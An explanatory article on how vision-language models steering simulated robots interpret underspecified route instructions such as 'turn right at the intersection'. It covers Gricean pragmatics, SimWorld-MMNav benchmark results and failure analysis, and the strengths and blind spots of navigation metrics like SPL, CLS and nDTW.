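# Literal and pragmatic reading of route instructions by vision-language models acting as embodied agents

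## What does "turn right at the intersection" ask of a robot?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both images and text as input. Most people know VLMs as chatbots that answer questions about photographs. Researchers also use them to steer robots. They give the model images from the robot's camera and an instruction in everyday language, and the model chooses the robot's next movement. This makes an embodied agent, a system that perceives a real or simulated place from inside it and acts there step by step.

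People leave a lot out when they describe routes. Although "turn right at the intersection" mentions only the turn, someone who hears it walks to the correct spot, crosses the street if the route continues on the other side, turns, and ends up on the new street. In *SimWorld-Robotics*, Zhuang, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed that VLMs steering a robot through a simulated city often treated this instruction as complete after a single rotation, and the robot then strayed from the intended path.

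### How a model that writes text can move a robot

An ordinary VLM outputs text, so a robot needs a program between the model and the motors. The program takes a picture, sends it to the model with the instruction and a list of permitted actions, finds the chosen action in the reply and carries it out. It then takes another picture and repeats the cycle until the model's reply indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a step limit. The permitted actions make up the agent's action space, and each one is a primitive action, the smallest thing the agent can choose to do.

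Zhuang and colleagues built their agent this way inside a simulator that generates city streets with buildings, pedestrians and traffic. Their prompt numbers the actions. Action 0 moves the robot 5 metres forward, 1 rotates it 90 degrees left, 2 rotates it 90 degrees right, and 3 and 4 shift it 5 metres sideways without rotating it. The number −1 is the completion claim, with which the agent reports that it has finished the current instruction. The model must reply in a fixed format with its reasoning, a new summary of events so far, and a list of action numbers. The list can be long, and on a clear stretch of sidewalk a sensible answer is five zeros, which move the robot 25 metres.

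Each round takes two calls to the model. In the first, the model receives the camera image, a colour-coded version of it (buildings purple, sidewalks and crosswalks yellow), the instruction and a running summary that carries information from one round to the next. It then writes a description of the scene. In the second call, it receives that description, the instruction, the compass heading and the list of past actions, but no images. From these it reasons in writing and picks an action, so its choice between walking and rotating depends on what the first call put into words.

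An agent like this works zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. Other developers train the model to output movements directly. According to *Embodied Multimedia*, a 2026 tutorial, developers usually build these vision-language-action models by encoding robot actions as extra tokens in the same vocabulary as words and image fragments, then fine-tuning a pretrained model to produce them. Both kinds of agent repeatedly take in an image and an instruction and output one or more actions.

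### Vision-and-language navigation

This research task is called vision-and-language navigation. An agent starts in a place it has not seen before, without a map, and must follow a natural-language instruction to a destination using only the view from where it stands. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trace the formal definition to 2018, when the first baseline model reached the goal in about 20% of runs in unfamiliar buildings. The best methods now exceed 85% in idealised simulations. Success rates were lower on a wheeled robot in ten real scenes, where one method fell from 61% in simulation to 22%, and another, which plans waypoints first and leaves the driving to a separate controller, reached 51%.

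A compact formula for the task appears in *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026). With the notation slightly simplified, it reads:

a(t) = π( I, o(t), H(t) )

Here a(t) is the action at step t, I is the instruction, o(t) is the current view, and H(t) is the history of earlier views and actions. The policy π maps I, o(t) and H(t) to an action. In a zero-shot agent, the policy is the VLM with its prompt. The run ends when the agent chooses STOP, and it counts as a success if the agent's final position is within a set distance of the target, typically 3 metres according to Wang and colleagues.

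The target in that definition is a place determined by the route. A task designer chooses the route first, and then a person or a program writes instructions for it. The agent has to infer the route from the instructions, which never describe it completely.

Zhuang and colleagues divide each route into subtasks, each with its own end position and heading. The agent sees one instruction at a time and gets the next when it correctly reports that it has completed the current subtask. If it reports completion wrongly, the run ends as a failure. Each instruction tells the agent to face a given compass direction, move along the road, turn at the intersection, or reach the destination. Each also comes with an expected view, a picture of what the robot's camera should show once the subtask is done.

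### One turn, written out

A turn in these tasks requires movement as well as rotation because of how the tasks are generated. A route planner computes the shortest path as a series of waypoints. Wherever the heading changes, the program inserts two subtasks. The first follows the road to a waypoint and ends with the old heading. The second is the turn, and the program captures its expected view at the next waypoint, with the new heading. The accompanying text follows a template such as "Turn left at the intersection and you should see this view." The turn therefore starts at one waypoint and ends at the next, so the robot cannot complete it by rotating on the spot.

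For example, a robot has travelled north along the right-hand sidewalk to the near corner of a crossing. The street in front of it is 20 metres wide, and the route continues east from the far corner. The robot can step 5 metres forward or rotate 90 degrees. "Turn right at the intersection" breaks down as follows.

| What the robot has to do | Where it is afterwards | Heading | Do the words mention it? |
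|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward, four times | Far corner, 20 m to the north | North | No |
| Rotate right, once | Far corner | East | Yes |
| Compare the current view with the expected view | Far corner | East | No |
| Make the completion claim | Far corner | East | No |

That comes to six actions and one comparison. Someone who followed the instruction literally would use only two actions, the rotation and the completion claim, and would leave the robot at the near corner, 20 metres south of where it should be. The robot's heading would be correct, so the mistake would show only in its position and its view.

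In this layout, rotating right at the near corner puts the robot off course for the full manoeuvre. The robot then faces east, so four steps forward take it down the near side of the new street instead of across the road. To recover using only rotations and forward steps, it must rotate back to the left, cross the road, and rotate right again.

But the turn does not always include the crossing either. If the route continued east along the near sidewalk, the robot might only need to rotate once at the corner. If the robot had come up the left-hand sidewalk and the route continued along the near side of the new street, it would have to rotate first and then cross the road it had been following. The same five words fit all of these cases, so the agent has to tell them apart using the layout of the street and, where it has one, the expected view.

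A speaker could not easily have specified four steps either, because the number depends on the width of the street and the length of the robot's step, and a person giving directions may know neither. This is an old observation about instructions in general. In the early 1990s, a University of Pennsylvania project called AnimNL tried to make animated human figures obey written instructions, such as those in a vacuum cleaner's manual. The project's entry in the laboratory report *CLiFF Notes* (Stone and Levison, eds., 1995) says that instructions assume a reader with the experience to understand them and the skills to carry them out, and that an agent's interpretation of an instruction must be able to change as the agent acts. Someone sent into the kitchen for the coffee urn does not need to know which object that is before setting off. Similarly, a robot at the near corner can start across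 without knowing how many steps the crossing will take, provided it keeps looking.

### What the speaker said and what the speaker meant

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how people convey more than their words express. He separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates, or conveys by saying it. One of his examples is route advice. A motorist beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or that it sells petrol, but the answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought otherwise, so the motorist can assume both.

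This depends on an assumption of cooperation, which Grice broke down into maxims. The two that matter most for a turn are the maxims of quantity, which are to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and to give no more. Grice had doubts about the second. He thought that too much information might merely waste time, and that the demand for relevance might cover the same ground. He also saw that extra information could do harm, because a hearer may suspect that it has some special point. For example, a pedestrian who hears "walk 20 metres over the crosswalk, stop at the kerb, then rotate 90 degrees clockwise" will wonder what is unusual about this crossing.

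A speaker who leaves out the crossing can still be following both maxims, as long as the listener can fill it in. Grice's definition requires the speaker to think that the hearer can work out, or grasp intuitively, what the words leave unsaid. That is a safe assumption with a human pedestrian. A person directing a robot makes the same assumption, usually without noticing, but has much less reason to expect it to hold.

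Grice framed his maxims around the exchange of information and remarked that the scheme needed broadening to cover directing other people's actions. This takes some care because an instruction, unlike a statement, is neither true nor false. For a route instruction, "what is said" corresponds to the action the words describe, and "what is meant" to the action the speaker evidently wants. A robot that reads "turn right" literally only rotates once, while one that reads it pragmatically does what the speaker evidently meant, including any unstated steps.

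Grice also supplied a test for telling the two apart. Speakers can cancel what they merely implicate without contradicting themselves. "Turn right at the intersection, but stay on this side of the street" is a good instruction, so crossing cannot be part of what the words themselves mean. "Turn right at the intersection, but don't change direction" makes no sense, because changing direction is part of what the words mean.

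### Gaps, double meanings, vague words and mistakes

An instruction is underspecified if its words do not state every step needed to carry it out. The steps it leaves out are implicit steps. Underspecification differs from ambiguity, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates the difference with a restaurant order. "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw will protest that the order didn't mean that, while a customer at a butcher's shop will not, even though "filet mignon" has the same single meaning in both places. The sentence omits a detail that can be inferred from the setting. "Turn right at the intersection" omits the crossing in the same way.

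An instruction is ambiguous in the everyday sense when it leaves a choice between candidates, as "stop at the glass tower" does if two glass towers are in view. *Vision-and-Language Navigation Today and Tomorrow* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way when it counts landmarks that an agent cannot tell apart as a source of ambiguous instructions. Under the stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expression is ambiguous only if it has more than one meaning, as with "stop at the bank" on a street beside a river. The practical problem for a robot is much the same in both cases, since it must pick one candidate or ask. The looser usage can mislead, though, as when Zhuang and colleagues call "turn right at the intersection" ambiguous. The problem they describe is that the phrase does not spell out a set of actions, so an agent could identify the correct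 intersection, the only one in view, and still not cross.

An instruction can also be vague. "Go a bit further" has one meaning and leaves out no step, but it sets no exact distance. 5 metres surely counts and 500 surely does not, but for some distances in between, no one could say. The robot only needs to choose a reasonable distance and be ready to correct it.

Some instructions are wrong. If someone says "turn right at the church" but the route goes left there, filling in missing details won't help, because the agent has to act against the words. It can be hard for the robot to distinguish a false instruction from a true one about something out of sight. Zhang and colleagues count landmarks that the agent can't see from its current position as another common difficulty, and a robot that can't find the church may be facing the wrong way.

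The word "turn" is itself ambiguous. It can mean rotating the body, as a dancer does, or changing route, as a driver does when entering a side street. Navigation research uses both senses. In the action spaces that Wang and colleagues describe, "Turn Right" is only a rotation by a fixed angle. Zhuang and colleagues use "turn right" for a 90-degree rotation and "turn at the intersection" for an entire subtask. Their prompt includes the warning "Turning once alone does not guarantee completion of the turning subtask", in which the first "turning" is a rotation and the second is a change of route.

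A robot that rotates once and stops might therefore have gone wrong in either of two ways. The model may have correctly interpreted "turn" as a change of route but failed to add what the speaker left out. Or it may have matched the word to the action with nearly the same name, and so picked the wrong sense. A clearer verb could fix the second error but would do little for the first. Neither sense of "turn" specifies the crossing, and even "take the street on your right", which can only mean a change of route, leaves open which side of that street the robot should end up on.

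## What did vision-language models do when told to turn?

The observation that models rotate once and then stop comes from a single benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark, SimWorld-MMNav (MM stands for "multimodal"), inside their city simulator and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025.

### Four hundred walks through generated cities

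A program generates the fictional cities. It lays out a branching network of roads, lines them with buildings, adds trees, benches and parked vehicles, and finally puts in pedestrians and traffic. Zhuang and colleagues generated 200 city maps for testing and set one easy and one hard task on each. In the easy tasks, the streets are empty and buildings are the only obstacles. The hard tasks add objects on the sidewalk, moving pedestrians and vehicles, and traffic lights that the robot has to obey.

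In their documentation for the simulator, Zhuang and colleagues describe the robot as a four-legged machine similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with a camera on its head. The low viewpoint makes intersections harder to recognise. The robot has to walk from the front door of one building to the front door of another. The average route is 500 metres, which takes at least 100 steps of 5 metres.

The instructions for all four kinds of subtask come with an expected view, but some give the robot much more information than others.

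| Subtask | What the text gives the robot | Where the program captures the expected view |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation alignment | A compass direction and a nearby landmark | At the start, facing along the route |
| Move along the road | A landmark near the intersection where the robot should stop | At the last waypoint before the turn, with the old heading |
| Turn at the intersection | Left or right | At the next waypoint, with the new heading |
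| Reach the destination | A description of the goal building and its position relative to the robot | At the end, facing the building |

Turn instructions have the least informative text of the four types. An instruction to move along the road might tell the robot to stop when it sees a large glass-panelled building with a light brick base. The text of a turn instruction gives only a direction, and the picture shows where the turn ends. A model that ignores or cannot interpret the picture can't tell from the instruction where to stop turning.

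### Why one rotation is never enough here

Every turn subtask ends one waypoint further along the route than the walk before it, so a robot that only rotates faces the right way but is one waypoint short. Zhuang and colleagues publish the task generator as pseudocode, so readers can check what else the turn requires.

The missing distance is the distance to the next waypoint, which is either a corner on the far side of a street or a point up to 17 metres along the sidewalk, three or four steps away. The simulator puts waypoints at all four corners of an intersection and every 17 metres along the roads in between. The pseudocode does not specify whether the heading stored at a waypoint is the direction in which the route arrives there or the direction in which it leaves. The robot should rotate and then walk if it is the direction of arrival, or walk and then rotate if it is the direction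 of departure. Both versions require walking, even when the route goes around the corner of a block without crossing a street.

The pseudocode also limits how many turns a task can contain. Every task starts with an alignment subtask and ends with a destination subtask, and each turn adds two more, so a task with one turn has four subtasks and a task with two turns has six. Zhuang and colleagues give a range of two to four instructions per task, so most routes can include no more than one turn, which the agent attempts after aligning itself and walking to the intersection.

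A wrong completion claim ends the run, so an agent gets only one chance at the turn. A robot that rotates at the near corner and reports that it is done can't later correct the mistake by crossing the street, and it can't attempt the final subtask.

### How far the models got

Zhuang and colleagues ran eight VLMs zero-shot on the easy tasks, using the two-call agent. The table's middle column shows the share of tasks each model completed from start to finish, and the right-hand column shows the share of each task's subtasks it completed, averaged over tasks.

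| Model | Full tasks completed (%) | Subtasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 8.3 | 46.35 |
| o3 | 5.0 | 42.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 37.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 33.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0 | 23.80 |
| InternVL 3 78B | 0 | 18.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0 | 16.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 15.36 |

The two models that completed any tasks, o3 and o3-pro, are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Zhuang and colleagues found that these models were better at judging distances and lining up with the destination, but do not report any difference in how the models handled turns.

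Many runs must have ended before the robot got near a turn. In a task with four subtasks, the agent has to complete two of them, or 50%, before it receives the instruction to turn. If all the tasks had four subtasks, GPT-4o's average of 33% would mean that at least a third of its runs ended before that instruction. For Gemma 3 the figure would be more than two-thirds. The low scores therefore mostly measure how badly these models walked to an intersection and stopped there, and are little evidence of how the models understood "turn right".

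In one variant of the agent, Zhuang and colleagues let GPT-4o decide only whether to go straight or turn at an intersection, and a path-planning program handled the individual movements. This hybrid turned more steadily than GPT-4o alone but completed almost exactly the same share of subtasks, 32.53%. The hybrid also had less fine control over its movements, which may have cancelled out a small benefit from better turning.

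The scores are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. For six of the eight models, Zhuang and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals, which they calculated with a standard method due to the statistician Edwin Wilson. When a model has no successes in n runs, the upper end of Wilson's interval is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 200 runs, the upper end of the interval would be 1.9%. The published upper ends are 3.85% for GPT-4o and 4.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which correspond to about 96 and 85 runs, so these models probably attempted fewer than half of the 200 easy tasks. The intervals for subtasks are wide, from 25% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 28% to 48% for Gemini, so the data do not show which model did better.

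There are no intervals for o3 and o3-pro. The score of 8.3% cannot come from a single pass through 200 tasks, since 16 successes would give 8.0% and 17 would give 8.5%. It could come from one success in 12 runs or 33 in 400. If the number of runs was closer to 12, the gap between o3-pro and o3 could be due to chance.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones do much better on some navigation tasks. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen more recent models a camera image and a few primitive actions, and the models completed between 38% and 83% of a set of indoor routes. In *UrbanGround*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models outdoors, on turn-by-turn verbal directions through a simulated Hong Kong, and success was lower, ranging from 6% to 42%. Neither group ran SimWorld-MMNav, and their routes, actions and scoring rules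 are too different for a direct comparison, so a current model might still cross the street without any trouble.

### What went wrong at the turns

In an appendix of examples, Zhuang and colleagues write that the model "often treats the subtask as complete after a single turning action", and they attribute this to an overly literal interpretation of the instruction. In the main text, they write that most models fail to interpret such phrases correctly.

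These statements are no more exact than "often" and "most." The same appendix includes figures showing other failures, including a robot that wrongly judges that it has reached an intersection when it is still far away and one that misses its destination because it sees the building from the side. It provides no figure or transcript for the turning error, so readers cannot check what the model wrote before it stopped, which would be the most direct evidence of how it understood the instruction.

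It is unclear what "treats the subtask as complete" means in practice. The model may have wrongly claimed completion, which would have ended the run with the robot at the near corner. But Zhuang and colleagues also write that the error makes the robot deviate from the intended path, which it could not do after the run had ended. Perhaps the model instead wrote in its running summary that it had made the turn, mistook which subtask it was on, and set off down the new street on the wrong side without making a claim. Both would count as partial execution.

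The only numbers about turns are in a table of common failures, which Zhuang and colleagues organise by subtask.

| Subtask | Failure | Share of that subtask's failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the intersection | Misjudged the distance to the intersection | 53.33 |
| | Did not detect the intersection | 28.33 |
| | Misidentified the landmark | 18.33 |
| Turning | Misinterpreted the turning pattern | 42.86 |
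| | Misunderstood the summary of past events | 42.86 |
| | Did not detect buildings ahead | 14.29 |
| Reaching the destination | Did not match the landmark from another angle | 60.00 |
| | Stopped too early to face the landmark | 30.00 |
| | Did not line up with the landmark | 10.00 |

"Misinterpreted the turning pattern" is the closest match for the literal reading, but Zhuang and colleagues do not define it. It could include a robot that rotates once and stops, but also one that turns left instead of right, crosses the wrong street, or rotates before crossing when it should have crossed first. Most of these mistakes do not come from reading the instruction too literally. The 42.86% is therefore best taken as an upper limit on the share of turning failures in the table that came from a literal reading, unless some failures of that kind were counted in another row.

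A turn can take several rounds, linked by the agent's running summary. The robot might rotate in one round and the model might write "turned right at the intersection", which is true of the rotation. In the next round, the model might take this note to mean that the whole subtask is finished and move on. Someone sorting failures could reasonably file this run under the summary or under the turning pattern. The error would come from the two senses of "turn", but the confusion would arise from the model's own note rather than the speaker's instruction.

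The failure to detect buildings is more clearly a failure of perception. According to the prompt, buildings filling the upper part of the picture mean that the robot is not facing along a sidewalk. A model that misses this cue may keep walking the wrong way.

### Three cases out of seven?

Zhuang and colleagues give these percentages without counts, but the percentages limit what the counts could be. The turning failures split into 42.86%, 42.86% and 14.29%, which are three-sevenths, three-sevenths and one-seventh, so for any sample of realistic size, the number of turning failures must be a multiple of seven. By the same reasoning, the number of failures on the way to the intersection must be a multiple of 60, and the number at the destination a multiple of ten.

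If the smallest possible counts are correct, the table covers 77 failures, of which 60 happened before the robot reached the intersection and 7 during a turn. Three of those 7 involved the turning pattern. These counts are inferred from the arithmetic, and the true numbers could be several times larger. But they fit the low subtask scores, which also suggest that many runs never reached a turn.

Three cases out of seven are too few to estimate with any precision how common the error is. The Wilson interval runs from about 16% to 75%, and moving a single failure from one row to another would change the share by 14 percentage points. Zhuang and colleagues also do not specify which models produced the failures or who sorted them. The table therefore does not show that 43% of turning failures are literal readings, either for VLMs in general or for any one model.

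The qualitative observation is better supported than the percentage. A few clear cases are enough to show that a kind of error exists, and Zhuang and colleagues could examine the runs directly. It is still unclear how often the error happens and how much it contributes to the low scores.

### The prompt had already mentioned the problem

The published prompts make clear that a turn involves more than a rotation, so a missing instruction does not seem to explain the error. Both calls to the model include a warning that turning once does not guarantee completion and an instruction to always check against the expected view. The prompt for choosing actions also includes the rule that a subtask is done only when the current view matches the expected one.

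This prompt included an explicit warning that one rotation may not be enough. If the models still rotated once and stopped, the error is harder to attribute to the wording of the route instruction alone, because a listener given that warning has a strong reason to look for a further step, however short the instruction is.

However, the warning doesn't specify what may be missing, and it doesn't mention crossing the street or walking at all. To find the missing step, the model has to compare two pictures, which is hard because they are so similar. A robot that has rotated at the near corner looks east along the new street. The expected view faces the same way from the far corner, perhaps 20 metres to one side, so many of the same buildings would appear in both. The model must notice that the angle is slightly wrong, conclude that the robot is on the wrong corner, and put this into words, because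 the call that chooses the actions receives only a description of the two views. A model could recognise that a turn may require more than a rotation, compare the views as instructed, and still judge that they match.

Zhuang and colleagues do not say when they wrote the warning. They may have added it after watching early versions of the agent stop at the near corner, in which case the example in the appendix might describe runs without the warning. If so, the error would be less surprising, and the warning may have made it less common.

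### No one measured how people would do

The results include no human score. The simulator lets a person steer the robot with a mouse and keyboard, so a comparison would have been feasible, but Zhuang and colleagues say they did no research with human subjects. The assumption that a person would carry out the missing steps is based on everyday experience of giving and following directions.

That assumption is safe for a pedestrian on a real street, but less safe for someone who sees the city through a camera at the height of a dog's head, moves in 5-metre steps, rotates only by 90 degrees, and fails the whole task after one wrong claim. Such a person would surely know that "turn right at the intersection" can include a crossing. It is much harder to say whether they could tell from a single picture that this particular turn included one, and on which corner it ended.

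The route planner found a path for every task, so every task has a solution. But it had the full map and did not use the instructions, so its success does not show that the words and pictures contain enough information to solve the tasks without a map.

Other benchmarks include human scores. People completed every task in Ju and colleagues' benchmark within the same 150-step limit as the models, so all the tasks can be done within it. In Zhou and colleagues' indoor tests, one person completed 94% of the routes, compared with 83% for the best model. SimWorld-MMNav has no human score, so readers can compare its models with each other but not with the human listener whose behaviour defines the correct reading.

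### Walking too far

GPT-4o often did too much, which literal reading alone doesn't explain, because it should mostly make models do too little. GPT-4o completed nearly as many subtasks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on average it closed 15.6% of the distance to the destination, compared with 31.3% for Gemini. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4o's inability to detect when to stop. It often walked past the goal and lost all the progress it had made.

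An agent that stops too early at turns and too late on straight stretches may be bad at recognising when it has finished, which would explain both errors without any special difficulty in reading "turn right". But the overshooting is also consistent with literal reading. In one appendix example, the robot had reached the correct intersection and its view already matched the expected one, but the landmark in the instruction was outside the camera's narrow field of view. A person would have looked around for the landmark, but the model kept the robot walking forward, waiting for the building to appear straight ahead.

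Zhuang and colleagues call this a lack of active perception, meaning that the model did not move the camera to get the information it needed. It also looks a lot like a literal reading of a different instruction. The robot was told to stop at the intersection when it saw the building, and it had not seen the building, so it did not stop. If that is what happened, a literal reading can make a robot walk too far as well as stop too soon, depending on what the instruction leaves out.

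### Frozen at a red light

Zhuang and colleagues mention pragmatic reasoning once more, in their results for the hard tasks. They ran only three models on these tasks because the reasoning models were too slow to react to traffic. GPT-4o completed 2.08% of the tasks, consistent with one success in 48 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 72B completed none.

Gemini had the fewest collisions with pedestrians and vehicles, averaging 4.29 per run, against 10.37 for GPT-4o and 11.73 for Qwen. But it had the most red-light violations, nearly eight per run, while the other two averaged about three. Zhuang and colleagues found that Gemini did stop at red lights, but often as soon as it detected one, even when the robot was already inside the intersection. The score counts each action that breaks the traffic rules, so a robot that stays there for several rounds may collect several violations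 from one mistake.

Like "turn right at the intersection", the instruction "stop at a red light" leaves part of its meaning unstated. A pedestrian should wait at the kerb when the light is red, but keep going if it changes halfway across. The rule is meant to keep people out of the way of traffic, so a robot that halts in the road defeats the rule's purpose even though it follows the wording. Zhuang and colleagues take this behaviour as a sign that both pragmatic reasoning and safety could be improved.

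The comparison with turning has limits. The robot had no route instruction to stop, and the published prompts do not mention traffic lights, so Gemini may have applied a rule learned in training. It may also have wrongly placed the robot on the sidewalk, where stopping for a red light ahead would have been correct. The turns are ambiguous in the same way, because a robot that stops at the near corner may have misread the instruction or mistaken that corner for the far one.

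## What do navigation scores show and hide about partial execution?

Most navigation scores depend on the robot's final position, and a robot that skips a street crossing ends up only a street's width from the right place. Depending on the score and the rules of the test, it may fail the whole task or receive no penalty.

### One route, two different mistakes

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a map marked in metres, where the first number is the distance east and the second the distance north. The goal is at (300, 220). Buildings block the diagonal, so the useful measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds the east-west and north-south distances together. Here it is 520 metres. The route has four subtasks:

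1. Face north.
2. Walk along the road to the near corner at (0, 200).
3. Turn right at the intersection. This subtask ends at the far corner, (0, 220), with the robot facing east.
4. Walk to the goal.

Zhuang and colleagues score tasks like this in three ways. Success requires the robot to stop near the right building and face it. Subtask success is the number of completed subtasks divided by the total. Distance progress is the share of the original distance that the robot has closed by the end:

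distance progress = max( (d0 − dT) / d0, 0 )

Here d0 is the Manhattan distance to the goal at the start, and dT is the distance at the end.

If a robot reads "turn right" literally, it completes the first two subtasks, rotates at (0, 200) and claims completion. The claim is wrong, so the run ends. Success is 0 and subtask success is 2/4. The robot is still 320 metres from the goal, so its distance progress is 200/520, or 38%.

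Another robot completes the same two subtasks but walks straight through the intersection instead of turning, and stops at (0, 400). Success is again 0 and subtask success is 2/4, but distance progress is only 40/520, or 8%.

Subtask success shows that both runs ended at the turn, but not that one robot turned without walking and the other walked without turning. Distance progress separates them, but only because the second robot kept going after its mistake. If it had stopped just after crossing, at (0, 220), it would have scored 42%, more than the literal robot. If it had gone on to (0, 440), it would have scored zero, the same as a robot that never moved. GPT-4o's overshooting lowered its distance progress in the same way.

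Distance progress also depends on where the turn comes. If the road north were 400 metres and the road east 100 metres, the literal robot would score 77% for the same mistake.

### When no one checks the turn

In many navigation tests, the agent gets the whole instruction at once and reports completion only once, at the end. Under those rules, the literal robot can rotate at the near corner, walk east along the near sidewalk and stop at (300, 200), across the street from the goal. Its distance progress is 500/520, or 96%.

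Whether this run counts as a success depends on the success radius, the maximum distance from the goal at which a robot counts as having arrived. The robot fails with the usual radius of 3 metres but succeeds with the 25 metres used in *GROKE* (Shami, Dey and colleagues, 2026), which had a language model follow walking directions through a street network from OpenStreetMap, a public map database.

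A position check can generally detect a missing step only if the step moves the robot further than the success radius. With a 25-metre radius, even a separate check at the turn would make no difference here, because the near and far corners are 20 metres apart and the robot already faces east.

The radius can't be arbitrarily small either. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended a default radius of twice the width of the agent's body, which came to 0.4 metres for some of their simulated agents. A robot that moves in 5-metre steps along a grid may be unable to get that close. In the worst case, the nearest grid point is half a step off in both directions, or about 3.5 metres from the target. For this robot and this street, a sensible radius is somewhere between 4 and 20 metres. Zhuang and colleagues define success as stopping "near"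 the building and do not give a radius.

Anderson and colleagues also suggested reporting results for a range of success radii, which could help to find runs where the robot failed to cross a street. If many failed runs became successes just as the radius passed the width of a street, the robots were probably stopping on the wrong side.

Distance progress also depends on how distance is measured. Anderson and colleagues recommended using the shortest path the agent could take, because a goal on the other side of a wall may be close in a straight line but far away on foot. A busy road can have the same effect. If the robot at (300, 200) may cross only at the intersection it left, it has to walk 300 metres back, 20 metres across and 300 metres out again. Those 620 metres are more than it had left to travel at the start, so its distance progress would fall from 96% to zero.

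### Passing the goal and taking the short way

Oracle success counts a run as successful if the agent came within the success radius at any point, even if it didn't stop there. The "oracle" is an imaginary helper who stops the agent at the best possible moment. In one of Shami and colleagues' test sets, oracle success was 78.4% and ordinary success was 66.4%, so in 12% of runs the agent entered the success radius but finished outside it. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues take a large gap between the two scores as a sign that agents have trouble learning when to stop.

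But the gap between success and oracle success counts only episodes in which the agent comes near the goal and doesn't stop there. An agent that stops before it gets near the goal fails on both scores and adds nothing to the gap. An agent could therefore misread every turn and still have identical success and oracle success.

Oracle success would be more useful for a single subtask. With a radius of 3 metres, the robot that misses the turn gets credit for passing through (0, 220), where the turn should have ended, but the robot that rotates on the spot does not. Subtask success gives both mistakes the same score. Oracle success would still be a poor replacement for ordinary success, because a robot can pass the right place without recognising it. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues insisted on an explicit completion claim and on judging the robot's position when it makes the claim.

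They also proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, which lowers the score for detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S · L / max(P, L)

N is the number of runs. For each run, S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and P is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

SPL makes the missed crossing look even better. The robot on the wrong sidewalk has walked 500 metres, while the shortest path to the goal is 520. With a 25-metre success radius, its score is 520/520, a perfect 1. If the formula did not cap scores at 1, the robot would score 520/500, or 1.04, because skipping the crossing shortened its path.

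*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a set of recommendations for testing robots that search for objects, lists further problems with SPL. Turning in place adds no length, so SPL does not penalise it. Long routes also leave more room for deviations than short ones. A skipped crossing is a large part of a 50-metre route but hardly noticeable in a 500-metre one.

### Comparing the whole path

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, objected that SPL hardly tests whether an agent follows instructions. They illustrated this with a winding route, on which an agent that ignored the route and went straight to the goal had an SPL of 1.0, while one that followed the route closely had 0.17. This problem was hard to see in the standard indoor dataset of the time because its routes were all shortest paths, so an agent that found the goal would usually have followed the instructions too.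 Zhuang and colleagues' routes are also shortest paths.

Jain and colleagues proposed coverage weighted by length score, or CLS, which multiplies two numbers:

CLS = coverage × length score

coverage = (1/n) Σ exp( −d / D )

length score = E / ( E + |E − P| )

The planned route has n points, and d is the distance from each one to the nearest point on the robot's path. D is the success radius. A point the robot passes through adds 1 to the sum, and a point far from its path adds almost nothing. P is again the length of the robot's path, and E is the coverage times the length of the planned route, which is how far the robot should have walked to cover that much of the route. In Jain and colleagues' drawing, CLS was 0.23 for the agent that ignored the route and 0.87 for the one that followed it.

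CLS does not take order into account, so a robot that visits the right places in the wrong order can still get full marks. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, addressed this with a method from speech recognition. Dynamic time warping pairs the points of two paths in order, allows one point to pair with several, and finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. The normalised score, nDTW, is:

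nDTW = exp( −total distance / (n · D) )

With a point every 20 metres, the planned route for the robot on the wrong sidewalk has 27 points. The first 11 match the robot's path exactly and the other 16 are each 20 metres away from it, for a total of 320 metres. With D at 25 metres, nDTW is exp(−320/675), or 0.62.

The table gives all the scores for the example, with distances measured along the street grid.

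| Score | Rotates and claims, radius 25 m | Misses the turn, radius 25 m | Wrong sidewalk, radius 25 m | Wrong sidewalk, radius 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtask success | 2/4 | 2/4 | No check | No check |
| Distance progress | 38% | 8% | 96% | 96% |
| Oracle success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SPL | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| CLS | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| nDTW | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

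Of the scores here, only CLS and nDTW show that something went wrong in the wrong-sidewalk run at a radius of 25 metres, and neither shows what it was. The run's nDTW of 0.62 could also come from a robot that took the correct turn and then wandered. With a radius of 3 metres, the wrong-sidewalk run's nDTW falls to 0.02.

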